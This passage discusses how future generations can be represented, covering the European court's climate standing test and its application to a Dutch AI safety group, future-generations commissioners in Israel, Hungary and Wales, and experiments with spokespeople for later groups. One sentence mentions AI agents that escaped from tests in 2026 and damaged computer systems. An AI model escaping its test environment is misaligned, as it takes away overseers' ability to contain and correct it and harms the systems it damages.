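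European human rights law doesn't allow an *actio popularis*, a case that someone brings in the general interest without being affected. Climate change affects nearly everyone, so the judges feared that an ordinary test would let almost anybody bring a case. An individual therefore has to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. All four women failed this test because, although heatwaves had made their lives harder, the judges were not convinced that any of them had a critical condition that ordinary precautions couldn't relieve.

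The judges were more generous to associations, partly because climate cases are expensive and complicated, and partly because collective action may be one of the few ways for people at a "distinct representational disadvantage" to be heard. An association that complains of a state's failure to protect people from climate change must meet three conditions:

1. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there.
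2. It must show that, in accordance with its statutes, it pursues a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected individuals within that country's jurisdiction. This purpose may be limited to collective action against the threats from climate change, or may merely include it.
3. It must show that it is "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for members or other affected individuals in the jurisdiction who face specific threats to, or adverse effects on, their lives, health or well-being from climate change.

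To decide whether an association meets the conditions, the European Court of Human Rights considers why it was founded, whether it is non-profit, what and how much it does in the country, who its members are, how representative it is, and how openly it governs itself. The court also considers whether hearing the association would serve the proper administration of justice. The association doesn't have to prove that any of its members could have sued alone.

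The Swiss association, which passed the judges' test, was a non-profit with more than 2,000 members, whose average age was 73, and its statutes committed it to climate protection on their behalf. Its members were only about one in 4,500 people in Switzerland, so the judges evidently didn't require it to have signed up most of the people at risk. Greenpeace helped start the association and pay for its case, which suggests that outside money needn't disqualify a group if the threatened people are really its members.

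The association's statutes also mentioned future generations, but it won standing to act for its members. The judges said that a state's legal duties under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to people now alive in its jurisdiction. They treated the burden on later generations as a reason to take associations seriously, but did not let unborn people be parties to the case. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, and left it to choose its own measures. Within weeks, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

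In *Who is afraid of actio popularis?* (Hohnerlein, 2024), a commentary published later that month, the lawyer Jakob Hohnerlein found the reasoning on standing more surprising than the recognition of a right to climate protection. The reasoning has the odd result that a woman with a weak heart may be unable to bring a case by herself, while an association she joins can bring one about the same heatwaves.

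### An AI safety group before the same court

A Dutch non-profit complaining that the Netherlands has failed to protect people from advanced AI would first have to try the Dutch courts. It would then have to persuade the judges in Strasbourg to extend a test they wrote for climate change, and they might refuse. If they agreed, the non-profit would easily meet the test's first condition by registering as an association.

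To meet the second condition, the Dutch group would need to rewrite part of its statutes. Many AI safety groups describe their purpose as reducing existential risk or helping humanity. The Dutch group would need to commit itself to defending the human rights of identifiable people in the Netherlands. A group with a worldwide mission could add this purpose, but the judges would look at what it had done in the country as well as its statutes.

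The third condition would be the hardest to meet. In the Swiss case, scientists had already linked heatwaves to deaths and identified older people as especially vulnerable. The Dutch group could point to the agents that escaped from tests in 2026, but those incidents damaged computer systems without showing a specific threat to anyone's life in the Netherlands. Forecasts of extinction vary widely, and the judges have said they can't accept an abstract complaint about worsening conditions. They could also ask whom the group represented. A think tank with 12 researchers and no members would have much more trouble answering than a group of 2,000 people who could vote on its plans.

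People already harmed by AI would have a stronger case. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after a computer program flagged them as high-risk. An association of those parents could name its members, show what they had lost and ask for a particular safeguard. An AI safety group could offer such an association its technical knowledge, as scientists did in the Swiss case.

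Speaking for unborn people would do little for the Dutch group's application. It might do better to recruit Dutch teenagers.

### Three national offices

Courts act only when someone brings a case, usually after a government has made its decision, but a public office can intervene earlier. *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), published by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, describes such offices as more or less independent bodies that promote long-term thinking and the interests of future generations in politics. Israel, Hungary and Wales each created one, with different powers.

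The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, as commissioner for five years. He could comment on bills in a dozen fields, including health, education and the environment, and could demand information from public bodies. Parliamentary committees had to give him time to prepare an opinion. He and his deputy, Nira Lamay, later explained that this gave the office a kind of power to delay bills, so a committee facing a deadline had good reason to negotiate with him over a bill's contents.

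Some members of the Knesset came to resent the commissioner's interference and the cost of his office. The Knesset could end the office without proving that he had done anything wrong. It appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010.

Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, after environmental campaigners had spent several years pressing for one. The president nominated candidates, and parliament elected one to a six-year term by a two-thirds majority and could dismiss the commissioner on grounds set out in law. The first, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents, tell polluters to stop and take some disputes to court. In a 2017 talk, Fülöp argued that an independent voice is needed because short-term interests, or a wish to avoid bad news, prevent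 people from acting on what scientists tell them.

Under a new constitution that took effect in 2012, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office and made the commissioner for future generations a deputy. Fülöp resigned that year. His successors had less independence but could still be useful. In 2018, Hungary's president asked the Constitutional Court to review a bill that would have let people dig wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit or notification. The deputy commissioner, Gyula Bándi, gave the judges an opinion on the danger to groundwater. They struck down the provision, partly for the sake of future generations.

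Wales created its commissioner under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years and can dismiss one who is unfit. The commissioner can review how a public body takes account of later generations and recommend changes, but has no veto. The public body has to publish its response and explain any decision not to follow a recommendation.

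The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds and crossed protected wetlands. After a public inquiry, a planning inspector recommended building it. Mark Drakeford, the head of the Welsh government, rejected it in 2019 because of its cost and the harm to the environment. Howe had helped make the case against the road, but the cost alone might have stopped it. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023, and the office kept its powers.

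| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Parliament | Parliament, by two-thirds | Ministers |
| Strongest power | Time to prepare opinions, which could delay bills | Investigations and, at first, action against polluters | Reviews that public bodies must answer |
| Who could remove the commissioner | Parliament, which simply left the post empty | Parliament, on legal grounds | Ministers, for unfitness |
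| Example | Bargaining with committees over bills | Opinion against unregulated wells, 2018 | Opposition to a motorway, 2017–2019 |
| What became of the office | Abolished in 2010 | Part of a larger ombudsman's office since 2012 | A second commissioner from 2023 |

### Can an ombudsman be both legitimate and effective?

A commissioner for future generations who can stop an elected government has great power without having won an election, but ministers may ignore one who can only give advice. JESC's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2023), a report from a Jesuit social centre in Brussels, raises the first worry when it asks whether such offices offer representation or "dictatorship in the name of the future".

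In *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, Beckman and Uggla (2017) defend an ombudsman who can investigate and criticise but not punish or compel. They argue that parliaments are more likely to accept such an office, and that it fits several ideas of democratic legitimacy because elected politicians still make the decisions. An ombudsman with such limited powers doesn't need the authority of a lawmaker, which helps explain how Ludvig Beckman can support the office while doubting that democracy requires votes or seats for unborn people.

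Beckman and Uggla also use the experience of existing ombudsmen to argue that an office without coercive powers can still matter. The Welsh rule on published replies suggests one way it could. Suppose a ministry wants to let companies use an AI system to decide who receives disability benefits, and a commissioner advises it to plan how officials could switch back to human decisions in 20 years. The ministry can reject her advice, but it must publish a reason that journalists and opposition politicians can attack. It may take the advice if its reason for refusing would be embarrassing.

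The three offices fit this argument reasonably well. The Israeli commissioner could delay legislation and lost his office, while the Welsh commissioner couldn't and kept hers. But three cases can't prove much, especially as Hungary reorganised all its ombudsmen at once. An office may also survive because it causes ministers little trouble, so its survival is poor evidence that it has helped anybody.

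Parliaments could instead appoint their own members to act for future people. *Protecting the interests of future generations*, a working paper on British politics, considers Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future alongside the Hungarian and Welsh offices, and recommends a House of Lords committee for future generations. Voters can remove the Finnish committee's members but not members of the Lords. A Lords committee would therefore be freer to disregard the next election, but would have a weaker claim to speak for the public.

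### The United Nations declaration

Governments worldwide accepted the general idea of protecting future generations when they adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Its principles and commitments include making better use of forecasts and considering the long-term effects of policies. The declaration isn't legally binding, so no individual or organisation can rely on it alone to take a government to court.

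The declaration took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations but did not create the post. It also scheduled a high-level meeting, during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028, to review progress. Governments have little formal reason to report their progress before then.

In December 2024, Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, though he also covers youth, culture and sport. His appointment came from the European Union's own programme rather than from the declaration. The European Parliament had to approve him with the rest of the Commission and can remove them together, so he is more clearly accountable than a self-appointed spokesperson.

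An AI safety group can quote the declaration to remind a government of what it promised. A minister who agreed to consider long-term effects can reasonably expect questions about the long-term effects of an AI law. But the declaration doesn't authorise the group to answer those questions on behalf of people in 2200.

### Does a spokesperson change decisions?

Even a legitimate representative is of little use if nobody listens to her. Japanese researchers have tested whether people do listen by asking them to bargain over money that later participants would otherwise receive. In the best-known experiment, published in 2017, the economist Yoshio Kamijo and his colleagues arranged students in chains of three-person groups and treated each group as a generation.

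Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share it. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger amount, both sums fell by 900 yen for every later group. If it took the smaller amount, the next group had the same choice. Five groups that always chose the smaller amount would earn a total of 13,500 yen, while five that always chose the larger would earn 9,000. But each group would earn more by taking the larger amount, and later groups couldn't reward or punish it.

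In 35 of the 60 groups, the researchers asked one randomly chosen member to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This member still received a share of the present group's money, and so had a financial reason to neglect the later groups. The other 25 groups had no spokesperson.

| | With a spokesperson | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 35 | 25 |
| Groups choosing the sustainable option | 21 (60%) | 7 (28%) |
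| Ordinary members who finally favoured it | 54% | 28% |
| Average length of discussion | 5 minutes 51 seconds | 3 minutes 31 seconds |

The spokesperson was one of only three people in her group, so her own support for the sustainable option could account for some of the difference. But the other members were also almost twice as likely to favour it as people in groups without a spokesperson, which suggests that she changed their minds. She made the most difference in groups that included people whose questionnaire answers indicated less concern for others.

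Of the 33 spokespeople for later groups whose final opinion the researchers could classify, 10 favoured the option that took money from those groups, even though they had a clear brief and had to announce their role to the others. Nobody from the later groups could dismiss them.

The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The participants were students at one Japanese university and may have tried to do what their professors seemed to want. They could also see the people who would play later, which is impossible with the people of 2200. The 60 groups also belonged to only 12 chains, and each group knew what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their decisions were not fully independent.

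Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, studied recordings of the same discussions. They found that groups also did better when someone opened the conversation from a neutral position and drew out the others. Having either this person or a spokesperson widened the range of ideas discussed. Since they used the same 60 groups, their paper helps explain the original result but doesn't replicate it.

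Later experiments have tested related methods on other people. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, found that asking people to imagine themselves in the next generation's position before choosing made them more likely to protect later participants. In an online experiment with 1,378 people, asking them to forecast what future generations would do raised the share who contributed to a common resource from 46 to over 60 per cent. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, reports two experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, in which knowing that a later generation would feel the effects made people more likely to behave sustainably.

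These results support the idea that people take better care of the future when something reminds them of it. If so, a government might get much of the benefit without appointing a representative, for example by requiring officials to write a page from the point of view of people in 2100 before they approve an AI law.

Some obstacles remain even when people care about future generations. Bayle (2026) studied a game in which a shared resource recovered only if enough of it was left, and found that people of the same generation could fail to coordinate and so harm later ones. Similarly, two countries might both want slower AI development for their grandchildren's sake, yet both continue because each expects the other to. A spokesperson for future people in each country wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada,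 Inoue and colleagues found that people made more sustainable choices when they believed that future members of their own group would benefit. Advocates may therefore win support more easily for future Americans than for future humanity.

The laboratory spokesperson also had a much easier job than an advocate for people in 2200. Everyone knew that later groups wanted more money and which option would give it to them, whereas the advocate would have to guess whether future people would prefer stricter licensing or earlier medicines. The experiment is therefore evidence that a representative can reduce neglect of future people, but it couldn't test whether she would understand their interests correctly.

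Some people have also proposed letting AI systems voice future people's interests in debates. A system could argue for several possible futures, and officials could change its assumptions and compare its answers. But somebody would have to decide what it should assume about people in 2200. If an AI company built the system and a government asked it whether to regulate AI companies, the company would have a strong interest in the answer.

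### What a private group could copy

A public trustee has a mandate from a parliament or government, usually has to explain her decisions, and works under someone who can remove her. Unborn people have not consented to her role, but living people have agreed on what she should do and can correct her if she does something else. A private group that appoints itself lacks this protection against its own mistakes.

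But the people who can correct a public trustee may also silence her for doing her job well. The Knesset could get rid of a commissioner whose interventions annoyed its members. Ministers can't abolish a campaign group in a free country, so it can oppose both the government and the opposition for years. An AI safety group can also act sooner, publishing its analysis of a new bill within days, while Hungarian campaigners needed several years to get a public office created. However, a group that depends on one donor may have to answer to that donor instead.

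An advocacy group could adopt some of a trustee's duties without waiting for a law. It could write a narrow purpose into its governing documents, such as opposing AI systems that would take away later generations' power to govern themselves, and require outside consent to change it. Officials could then compare the group's behaviour with that purpose. If the group invoked future generations to support an unrelated tax change, they could ask it to explain.

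The Welsh duty to reply would also be fairly easy to copy. The group could publish every submission that claims to act for future people, along with its reasons, its estimate of the burden on people alive now and the best objection it has received. It could promise to answer serious criticisms within 60 days and say which ones changed its position. A patients' association that thought a proposed pause would delay treatment could then get a public answer to that concern.

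The group would have to do more to copy the power of removal. It could set up a panel of perhaps 15 people, most of them members of the public drawn by lot, and let the panel dismiss whoever speaks for future generations in the group's name. Donors and staff would have no vote on the panel, and the spokesperson would serve a fixed term. The panel would need access to the group's files and a budget that managers couldn't cut during an inquiry. The panel could also misjudge the interests of people in 2200, but its members wouldn't owe their jobs to the spokesperson.

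These promises are only as strong as their enforcement. A board that can rewrite the statutes at its next meeting could abolish the panel as easily as the Knesset abolished its commission. Outsiders may find it hard to stop this in court, and Musk's suit against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether the company had betrayed its mission. The group could require the panel to consent to any change in its own powers, and publish that rule so that officials would notice if it disappeared.

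Only a government or parliament can grant the power to demand documents from a ministry or to oblige ministers to answer recommendations. A group that thinks future generations need a public office with these powers can campaign for one, as the World Future Council, a private organisation with up to 50 eminent members, did in *Ombudspersons for Future Generations* (Göpel and Pearce, 2013). The commissioner appointed to such an office may disagree with the group that campaigned for it.
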